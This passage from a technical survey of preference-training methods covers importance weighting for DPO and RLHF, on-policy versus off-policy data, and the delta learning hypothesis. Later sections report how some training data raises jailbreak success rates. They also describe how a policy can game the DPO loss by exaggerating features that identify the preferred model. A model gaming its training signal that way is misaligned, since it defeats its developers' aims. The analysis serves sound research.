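If the current policy π_θ had written the responses, π_θ would take the place of μ. The last factor would stay the same, because annotators judge the text and not its author. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels that factor and leaves the importance weight:

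w = (π_θ(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)) × (π_θ(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x))

With unlimited data, multiplying each record's loss by w gives the same average loss as fresh comparisons from π_θ.

In the sleep example, the SFT model wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a modest shift changed these to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. A comparison of B with C therefore gets a weight of (0.3/0.3) × (0.35/0.2) = 1.75. The SFT model produces that pair 12% of the time. Multiplying by the weight gives 21%, which is how often the shifted policy would produce it.

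The formula requires that the data policy can produce every response the current policy can (shared support), and that the developer knows μ(y|x) for every response in the dataset. Language models formally meet the support requirement, but responses missing from a finite dataset still can't be reweighted. The second requirement is easy to meet if the developer's own SFT model generated the responses and the checkpoint still exists.

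### Why the weights become unusable

A response's ratio is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose every token of a 200-token response is about 5% (0.05 nats) more likely under the current policy. The differences add up to 10 nats, so the response's ratio is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. If the same is true of the other response, the pair's weight is about 5 × 10⁸. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons whose other weights are all 1, this pair would have 99.998% of the total weight, so training would depend almost entirely on one annotator's choice.

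The loss can be just as unstable even when no single pair is so extreme. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then N weighted comparisons estimate the loss only about as precisely as N · e^(−s²) equally weighted ones. For 10,000 comparisons, that is about 3,700 at s = 1 and about one at s = 3.

A common remedy is to raise every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. This multiplies s by η, so at s = 3 the 10,000 comparisons are worth about 1,050 with η = 0.5 and 9,100 with η = 0.1. It also introduces bias, because the weighted comparisons now imitate samples from a policy proportional to μ^(1−η) · π_θ^η, which lies between the old policy and the new one. In the sleep example, the share of comparisons between B and C should rise from 12% to 21%, but it reaches only 16% with η = 0.5 and 13% with η = 0.1, and it stays at 12% with η = 0, where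 every weight is 1.

### Correcting the reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. As is standard, the SFT model writes all the responses in this setting, so μ is known and equals π_ref.

Ackermann and colleagues compare two sets of reward-model parameters. With unlimited comparisons from the SFT model, ordinary training finds θ°, the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from that model. But PPO uses the reward model to score the current policy's responses, so at a later step it needs θ\*, the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy. By definition, θ° can't do better than θ\* on those pairs, and it usually does worse, which introduces error into the policy updates. Collecting more SFT comparisons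 brings the estimate closer to θ°, not θ\*, which is why they call ordinary reward modelling "inconsistent" once the policy has changed.

The argument depends on misspecification. If some reward model in the family reproduced every true preference probability, the source of the pairs wouldn't matter, and θ° and θ\* would agree wherever both policies have support. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the family, which can happen when preferences form a cycle or when the reward model is too simple.

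The padding example shows the second case. Let responses A, B, C and D be 1, 2, 3 and 4 pages long, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 0. D is the padding, which the SFT model writes once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose the reward model can only score a response as its length times a single number θ. On the SFT model's comparisons, the best θ is almost exactly 1, which puts D one point above C. PPO trains the policy on this score until, say, it writes C and D half the time each. On pairs from that policy, the best θ is −2, which correctly puts C two points above D.

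The corrected reward model is accurate only for responses the current policy writes, and it scores the dismissive one-liner A four points above C. If the KL penalty still measured distance from the SFT model, with β = 1, the optimal policy would write A 92% of the time. If the penalty instead measures distance from the current policy, which no longer writes A, the optimal policy writes C 88% of the time. This is why Ackermann and colleagues update the reference policy whenever they retrain the reward model.

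The example also shows how much data the correction can need. A comparison of C with D would have a weight of 2.5 × 5,000 = 12,500, but there is a 67% chance that 10,000 comparisons from the SFT model include none. If they include one, its label has a 12% chance of being wrong.

#### What the error bound covers

Let W be the largest possible weight, C_l the largest possible loss on one comparison and N the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's expected loss on pairs from the current policy exceeds the best in the family by at most

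4W · R_N + W · C_l · √(2 log(2/δ)/N)

R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random labels on N comparisons. For the usual kinds of model it shrinks as N grows, so the whole bound goes to zero if W is finite.

W multiplies both terms. With reward scores between −1 and 1, δ = 0.05 and the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments, the second term is about 0.01 if W = 1. If W = 5 × 10⁸, it is more than 5 million, and reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 10²¹ comparisons.

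Even a tight bound would not guarantee a good policy, because it concerns how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses from one fixed policy, and PPO changes that policy at the next update. The best reward model in the family may also be poor. Ackermann and colleagues say that RLHF with corrected reward models need not converge to an optimal policy. Their proof also uses the full weights, whereas their language-model experiments flatten them heavily.

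They add a second bound, on how much worse an ordinary reward model is than a weighted one. That bound doesn't shrink to zero with more data, but it is only an upper limit, so the actual difference could still shrink to zero.

#### The staged algorithm and its results

In theory the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) works in stages:

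1. Sample pairs from the SFT model, label them and train an ordinary reward model.
2. Run PPO for a fixed number of samples, 100,000 in the main experiments.
3. Compute the weight of every original comparison under the new policy and retrain the reward model with those weights.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty and reset PPO's critic and optimizer state.
5. Return to step 2.

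Longer stages worked better than frequent retraining, though the theory alone would suggest the opposite. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because the critic is inaccurate for a while each time the reward model changes.

They tested the method on Reddit summarisation and on AlpacaFarm with its longer examples removed. They used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. OCRM ran for three stages. WPO, explained below, is a weighted version of DPO.

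| Task and model | SFT | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
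| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM did best in every row, though only the first row averages several runs. It also beat PPO by 70.4% to 57.0% when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and the final judgements, so the gain isn't limited to one reward model. Training took modestly longer, at 653 minutes compared with 549 for PPO.

It is much less clear that the importance weights caused the gain. In the main runs, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 by mixing a tenth of the new distribution into the denominator, then raised it to the power 0.001. No comparison could then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that had become 100 nats less likely still had a weight of 0.90. They say the exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for AlpacaFarm's 106-token responses, a geometric mean over one response would need an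 exponent near 0.01.

With weights this close to equal, the retraining loss differs little from the ordinary loss. The ablation, which used one run per method on summarisation with Pythia 1B, also suggests that the weights have little effect. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The two-stage gain of 1.1 points over moving the reference alone is smaller than the variation between runs in the main experiments, which was about three points. No run retrained the reward model without weights, so the ablation does not measure their effect directly.

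Increasing the exponent had no consistent effect. Four exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave results from 70.0% to 74.3%, and the largest exponent did not give the best result. PPO scored 64.4% in the same set of runs.

The clearest case for full weights is a small demonstration with a reward model of only four hidden units and a two-dimensional action in place of text. The weighted method came close to the best policy in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. A reward model that small is badly misspecified, so the weights have an error to correct, and the actions are short, so the weights don't grow too large. Large language models are the opposite in both respects, with a flexible reward model and very long responses.

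### Weighting DPO by drift from the reference policy

The same ratio can multiply the DPO loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, do this for DPO and IPO and call the DPO version IS-DPO. They start from the way DPO restrains the policy. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, when ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

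log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. If both responses are sampled from the current π_θ and then held fixed, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so DPO on fresh samples includes a working KL penalty. On samples from π_ref, the two gradients align only near the start of training. As the policy drifts, the squared term can push probability towards responses outside the data.

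Nguyen and colleagues check this on a toy problem with four possible actions by comparing the direction of the true KL gradient with that of the squared term's gradient. At low β, where the policy moves far from the reference, the two directions diverge and can even be opposite. With importance weights, they stay closely aligned at every β tested.

The weight on a comparison is

w = (π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) × (π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), but never more than a cap ε

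The printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and ε, but this is evidently a slip, since the text describes ε as an upper limit. If π_ref wrote the responses and has the same support as π_θ, the uncapped version is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss. The best cap in the paper's summarisation tests was e, about 2.7, so a pair with a true weight of 5 × 10⁸ would count less than three times as much as a pair with a weight of 1.

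On Reddit summarisation with Llama-3.2-3B, IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at each β. Under a weak penalty (β = 0.01), most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO levelled off. The gains on public preference data were smaller:

| Test | DPO | χPO | IS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, GPT-4 win rate | 71.1% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic HH, reward-model win rate | 81.8% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
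| UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.81% | 6.85% | 6.33% |
| UltraFeedback, MT-Bench score | 5.39 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

A cap limits large weights but not small ones. If DPO makes both 200-token responses in a pair 0.05 nats per token less likely, the pair's weight falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the pair stops affecting training. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, and describe the effect as a form of early stopping.

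Early stopping is useful, but it doesn't imitate online data. Uncapped ratios average exactly 1 over everything π_ref could write, so when the average in a dataset drops far below 1, much of the current policy's probability has moved to responses the dataset doesn't contain. Online DPO would sample those responses and get labels for them, while IS-DPO can only stop learning from the old ones. Comparing IS-DPO with ordinary DPO stopped at its best checkpoint would show how much the weights contribute beyond early stopping.

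### Weighted preference optimization

Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the denominator. In its basic form, it multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = π_θ(y_w|x) × π_θ(y_l|x)

Pairs count more if the current policy would probably write them. The raw probability of a long response is tiny, so a common version of the weight uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Raising the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05 nats multiplies this weight by e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, however long the responses are. WPO also treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by making both responses improbable.

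Ackermann and colleagues object that this correction is exact only if the data policy is uniform, meaning that it gives every response the same probability. Only then is the missing denominator a constant that makes no difference. An SFT model is far from uniform. In the sleep example, B against C makes up 19% of the SFT model's comparisons between different responses and should make up 32% under the shifted policy. The basic WPO weight instead lowers its share to 18%, because WPO has no term to compensate for the pair being rare in the data.

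WPO also reweights data that need no correction. If the current policy wrote every pair, the exact weights are all 1, but WPO still gives common responses more weight than rare ones. Ackermann and colleagues concede that assuming a uniform data policy may be reasonable when nobody has access to the real one.

They also report that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments despite this flaw, but the results are mixed. WPO beat DPO by 1.0 to 3.3 points in three of the four summarisation settings, but lost by 0.3 in the fourth and by 1.5 and 3.1 on AlpacaFarm. Only the 3.3-point gain is based on more than one run.

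### Maximum Preference Optimization

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, use the same term for something different. In Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), the action is a choice between the two responses already in the record. The policy chooses y_w with probability

p_θ = π_θ(y_w|x) / (π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x))

Every record shows the outcome of both choices, 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, so MPO treats the data as if each response had been chosen with probability ½. The importance weight on a choice is its probability under the policy divided by ½. The preference part of the loss then reduces to −p_θ, where p_θ is the policy's probability of choosing the preferred response.

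The weight therefore corrects for which of the two responses the policy favours, but not for how often the pair appears. For the shifted policy in the sleep example, choosing C over B has a weight of 2 × 0.35/0.65 ≈ 1.08, compared with 1.75 for the full importance weight. If both responses become 22,000 times as likely, MPO's weight doesn't change.

MPO also replaces the KL penalty with ordinary supervised training on the data used to train the reference model, so it needs neither a reward model nor a reference model in memory. The gradient of −p_θ almost vanishes when the policy strongly favours either response, including the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues therefore start with a logarithmic loss, which trains the policy faster, and switch to −p_θ later.

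The first experiment used Mistral-7B and Anthropic's HH data. MPO without its supervised term and DPO both averaged 62.0% accuracy over a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% after SFT and 59.1% for IPO. The second experiment began with SFT on maths problems. Preference training on HH then lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO but raised it to 67.1% with MPO. MPO's supervised term kept training the model on the maths data during this stage, and DPO had no such term. This probably explains the difference better than importance weighting does.

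### Comparisons pooled from closed models

All these methods are hard to apply to UltraFeedback and similar datasets, because some of the responses came from models whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. The table shows a pair of 200-token responses, each of which starts out equally likely under the current policy and the data policy. The log-probability of each response under the current policy then rises by 0.05 nats per token.

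| Method | What stands in for μ | Change in the pair's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weight | μ itself | × 5 × 10⁸ |
| OCRM, main settings | The SFT model | × 1.002 |
| IS-DPO, best cap | π_ref | × 2.7 |
| WPO, per-token version | A constant | × 1.11 |
| MPO | Nothing; pairs keep their original frequencies | None |

OCRM and IS-DPO correct for drift from a known starting model. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their method needs the SFT model's probability for every response and assumes that the SFT model wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues used π_ref in the denominator even though they trained on HH and UltraFeedback, which contain responses from other models. The code still runs, because π_ref's probability can be computed for any text, but the result isn't the ratio the derivation requires.

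The error is largest at the start of training. Suppose a closed model generated A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and training starts from the SFT model in the sleep example. An exact correction would give comparisons of A with B a weight of 5 and comparisons of B with C a weight of ⅓. IS-DPO gives both a weight of 1, because π_θ still equals π_ref. Training therefore begins as ordinary DPO on another model's responses, and the weights change only as π_θ moves away from π_ref. The improvement over DPO on HH is evidence that limiting drift helps, but not that the method corrected for the source of the data.

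WPO and MPO don't need probabilities from the policy that generated the data, so they can use responses from any source. But MPO doesn't change the mix of pairs, and WPO corrects it only under an assumption that no language model satisfies. None of the four methods recovers the comparisons that the current policy would have produced.

A developer could try to estimate μ by training a model to imitate all the responses in the dataset, both preferred and rejected. That model would have to be very accurate, because an error of 0.05 nats per token changes the ratio for a 200-token response by a factor of 22,000. Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish the dataset's responses from the policy's own and convert its confidence into a ratio. This needs only samples, not probabilities, but if the classifier can easily recognise the other models' style, nearly every response in the dataset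 gets a ratio close to zero.

Even knowing every model's probabilities wouldn't be enough to reweight UltraFeedback. The two responses in a pair are usually not independent draws, so multiplying their probability ratios gives the wrong weight. PEPO, the ensemble method for data from an unknown policy, doesn't use ratios.

#### A test of WPO on speech from outside sources

In October 2026, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang) tested WPO on data much like the hard case. The trained models generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred response in each pair was either a human recording, which has no data-policy probability, or the output of a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. The rejected response was the trained model's own.

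The table shows word error rates (the share of words a speech recogniser transcribes wrongly), so lower is better. The two figures in each cell are for the LibriTTS and SEED test sets. NCA (noise contrastive alignment) is an alternative to DPO that scores the two responses separately.

| Model trained | Preferred speech | Before training | DPO | WPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 3.87 / 4.27 | 4.59 / 6.33 | 4.81 / 6.58 | 3.76 / 3.74 |
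| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 / 4.27 | 3.27 / 2.60 | 3.22 / 3.29 | 3.62 / 3.24 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human recordings | 9.50 / 4.27 | 18.12 / 5.25 | 13.03 / 4.58 | 9.71 / 3.97 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 / 4.27 | 7.54 / 4.46 | 7.59 / 4.77 | 7.20 / 4.52 |

WPO did better than DPO in three of the eight comparisons. It reduced the damage that human recordings did to GPT-SoVITS but did not prevent it. Changing the loss to NCA helped more, with fewer errors than WPO in seven of the eight. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 for CosyVoice with human recordings, the LibriTTS error rate rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO, while NCA stayed at 3.7%. The figures are single estimates, so small differences mean little. The study also applied its own weighting scheme on top of every loss, although a separate test found no benefit from it.

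The likelihoods in the same study illustrate the problem with a missing denominator. Before training, CosyVoice gave its own speech an average log-likelihood of −2.53 nats per token, compared with −2.73 for human recordings and −2.26 for Qwen3-TTS's speech. At those averages, WPO's per-token weight would be about 1.3 times as large for a response from Qwen3-TTS as for one from CosyVoice. Responses from a more predictable source can look more on-policy than the policy's own samples, so a high probability under the current policy doesn't show that the policy would have produced the response often.

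## When responses from other models help

Another model's responses, which the reweighting methods treat as a distortion to correct, can contain behaviour that the model in training hardly ever produces. Reweighting the trained model's own samples can't supply that behaviour.

On-policy comparisons can contain almost no direct evidence about the best response, even if their labels are perfect. Suppose a weak model answers the sleep prompt with the structured plan once in 1,000 attempts. If it writes two responses to each of many similar prompts, only about 0.2% of the pairs include a plan. With 64 responses per prompt, about 6% of prompts get at least one plan. If a stronger model writes the plan 60% of the time, 84% of its pairs include one.

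### Two sources over two rounds

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with different amounts of training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B, and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, had only been through SFT.

Each model trained with DPO for two rounds, each using either UltraFeedback's pairs or pairs of the model's own responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. For each round, the model's own responses were sampled afresh and the reference policy was reset to the model at the start of that round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

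| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses, then UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses twice | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

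After one round, Llama had gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr had gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Llama did best without UltraFeedback.

The Phi-2 results are weak evidence because most of the differences in that column are no larger than expected by chance. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

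The shared labeller makes this comparison better controlled than most, but the two kinds of pair were still built differently. Each UltraFeedback pair combined the response that GPT-4 had scored highest out of four with one picked at random from the other three. Each of the model's own pairs was two samples drawn at a fairly low temperature of 0.7, and such samples tend to be alike. Pairing the best and worst of many samples would have given the model's own data more contrast and might have narrowed Zephyr's gap.

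Zephyr was an early success with other models' responses. In 2023, a team at Hugging Face fine-tuned Mistral-7B on synthetic dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's labels. The team reported that the resulting model beat Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench. The 20.8% run largely repeats that recipe with PairRM's labels, and the 13.7% run uses Zephyr's own responses for comparison.

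### Are there really two stages?

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model writes good responses too rarely to learn much from its own samples, so it benefits from diverse responses that show what the labeller prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses, and the quality of the data matters more. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second by training on UltraFeedback.

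They initially based these assignments on the win rates in the table. At that point the account is circular, because "Zephyr was in the injection stage" means only that UltraFeedback helped it more. Two further experiments could make the account more than a restatement of the win rates.

The first experiment trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are as off-policy for Zephyr as UltraFeedback is, and a GPT-4 judge chose Llama's responses over UltraFeedback's preferred ones 58.8% of the time. Yet after a first round on Llama's pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.5%, about the same as after a first round on its own responses. When the first round used UltraFeedback instead, Zephyr reached 29.3% after a second round on Llama's pairs, compared with 23.8% after a second round on UltraFeedback and 33.3% after one on its own responses.

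So neither a different author nor higher quality explains UltraFeedback's first-round advantage. Sun and colleagues attribute it to diversity within pairs, which they define as the average difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This measure is odd because large positive and negative differences cancel out. Their main evidence is that the difference fluctuated more during training for UltraFeedback than for Llama's pairs. Responses from two different models also tend to differ more in quality than two from the same model, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this quality gap from that of diversity.

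The second experiment was a "boundary test" that a developer can run before training:

1. For each of 2,000 prompts, take two responses from the current policy and two from the dataset.
2. Have PairRM compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's.
3. If the dataset wins more of these comparisons, train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on the policy's own responses.

The cost is about 3% of one pass through the training data. The policy's share of wins was 0.62 for Llama, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, and Zephyr's share rose to 0.66 after training on UltraFeedback. (The paper's formula describes the score as the dataset's share, but the results make sense only if it is the policy's.)

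The test is based on an ideal distribution in which the difference between two responses' log-probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. For the sleep prompt, this distribution would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The aim is to find out whether the policy or the dataset's source ranks responses more like the ideal distribution. Nobody can compute how UltraFeedback's source ranks them, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses higher probability than the other's. This held for the policies in 84% to 97% of comparisons, but they could not check it for UltraFeedback's source. Under this assumption, the test only has to check whose responses PairRM prefers.

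Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and repeated the original three with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs. The test picked the better of the two sources in 22 of 24 choices. In one miss, Llama collapsed to 12.7% when it trained with SLiC-HF on its own responses after UltraFeedback. The other miss was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. The score of 0.58 favored another round on its own responses, but that added only 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this miss to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's in a separate check. But PairRM's comparison of the same two sources had given the opposite result, so this explanation amounts to a disagreement between judges.

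The test therefore doesn't depend on the outcomes it predicts, whereas the original stage assignments did. But it measures relative quality, which doesn't require a theory of stages. It also fits poorly with the claim that diversity matters more than quality in the first stage. Llama's responses beat UltraFeedback's, and UltraFeedback's beat Zephyr's, so the test would probably have favored Llama's responses for Zephyr's first round, where they did no better than Zephyr's own. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the same policy can be in different stages for different datasets or preference models. A stage therefore depends on the dataset and labeller as well as the policy, and isn't a point in the model's development.

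### The quality gap within a pair

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't involve stages. They propose that a model can learn from a pair of responses that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. Lambert similarly notes that the answer labeled "chosen" only has to be better than the alternatives and may still be wrong.

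The paper's simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Preferring two to three lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers left it at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated beyond both examples, because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

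The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used about 265,000 prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. A small model wrote every preferred response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. Nobody judged the pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of the model behind the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
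| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many larger models | 63.0 |

The best small-model dataset matched data that relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. It also matched the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B, averaging 55.0 compared with 54.8.

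Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than the Tülu model only on average. It beat Tülu on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Those seven account for about 85% of Tülu's total gain, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The 1.5B model is clearer evidence that a weaker model's responses can help. It was worse than Tülu on nine benchmarks, but training on its responses still improved Tülu on eight of them. Tülu's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5B model itself scored 66.2. The average gain, however, was only about two points.

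Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses helped little once they were about as good as Tülu's own.

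The two datasets that made the model worse both paired preferred responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. This fits Matrenok and colleagues' explanation for DPO's difficulties with stronger models' responses, since the model learns to avoid answers better than its own. A small gap between the preferred and rejected responses may also have contributed, and the two causes are hard to separate when the models are this strong.

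#### Why two weak teachers can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The student and two teachers are linear classifiers that answer yes or no, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the true ones. The loss has zero gradient on questions where the teachers agree. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. On average it moves in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the better and worse teachers' parameters, each scaled to length one.

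Moving a little in that direction improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0

where α₀ belongs to the student, α_c and α_r to the better and worse teachers, and s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the first term is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors are random, s is usually close to zero when there are many parameters. With more than 2,000, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

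The analogy is weakest in its assumption that errors are random. If the better teacher's errors all pointed the same way as the student's while the other teacher's were unrelated, the second term would be about 0.38, four times the useful term, and training would make the student worse. Language models may well share errors, because they learn from overlapping web text and often from each other's outputs.

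A larger model can be less safe than a smaller one. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, meaning that adversarial prompts more often get it to comply with harmful requests. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered its average jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may explain much of the fall. But always labelling the larger model's response as preferred would also reward that model's weaknesses.

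### How open recipes mix sources

The preference data in *Tulu 3* (2024) included responses from both the developers' own models and other instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response, regardless of which model wrote it.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI tried to modernise a similar pipeline by replacing the older response generators with better ones, but this brought no improvement over the OLMo 2 data. The developers think the new models were all so good that the preferred and rejected responses did not differ meaningfully. They then built GPT-judged pairs with a deliberately wide gap in quality, which clearly outperformed the old data. Pairs in the style of Geng and colleagues improved different benchmarks, so the final recipe combined both kinds.

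Other experiments also favour mixtures. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared DPO on a model's own responses with DPO on existing responses from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA preference dataset. The two sources differed by less than a point on every reported score, and a balanced mixture did best. A developer can make such a mixture without full online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of the model's own responses before training and adding it to an existing dataset.

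Work from 2026 leaves the role of the quality gap less certain. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) supports its importance for reasoning tasks. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked as well as training on all 16,500, and sometimes better. Differences in how coherently one step followed from another were especially useful for choosing which pairs to keep.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) reports much less encouraging results. It paired responses from a 4B or 32B Qwen3 model with responses from a 0.6B one. The average benchmark changes ranged from a fall of about 1% to a gain of about 1.6%, and many were close to zero. Results were modest even for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompt set was designed for, so a poor match between prompts and model doesn't explain them. The quality gap between a 32B model and a 0.6B one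 should be very wide, so a wide gap doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

### Learning to recognise the source

If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can lower its training loss by learning what distinguishes the two models. Suppose the first model always opens with a certain phrase, the second never does, and the policy initially uses the phrase in 1% of its responses. Raising that to 50%, with no other change to the responses, multiplies the odds of the phrase by 99. At β = 1, this cuts the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.01.

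Disagreement among annotators normally limits how far training separates preferred responses from rejected ones. But when the label records only which model wrote the response, there is no disagreement, so the loss keeps falling as the policy exaggerates any features that identify the preferred model's responses.

*AIR* (2025) reports an experiment that points to this problem. In the baseline, half of the responses came from the model being trained and half from other models, and either kind could be preferred or rejected. Two variants kept the same proportions, but the model's own responses were always preferred in one and always rejected in the other. Both did substantially worse than the baseline. When the model's own responses are always rejected, DPO may do damage just by making them less likely. That can't explain the variant in which they are always preferred, so a shortcut based on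 the source of the responses is a plausible cause.

The most detailed evidence concerns safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF and responses from several sources. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a standard jailbreaking benchmark. The table shows the results averaged over the six models, and lower is better. Under the first measure, an attack succeeds if GPT-4o gives the response the highest harmfulness score. Under the second, it succeeds if the response contains none of the usual refusal phrases.

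| Preferred response | Rejected response | Success by GPT-4o's judgement | Success by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen response | Model's own | 56.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% | 63.2% |
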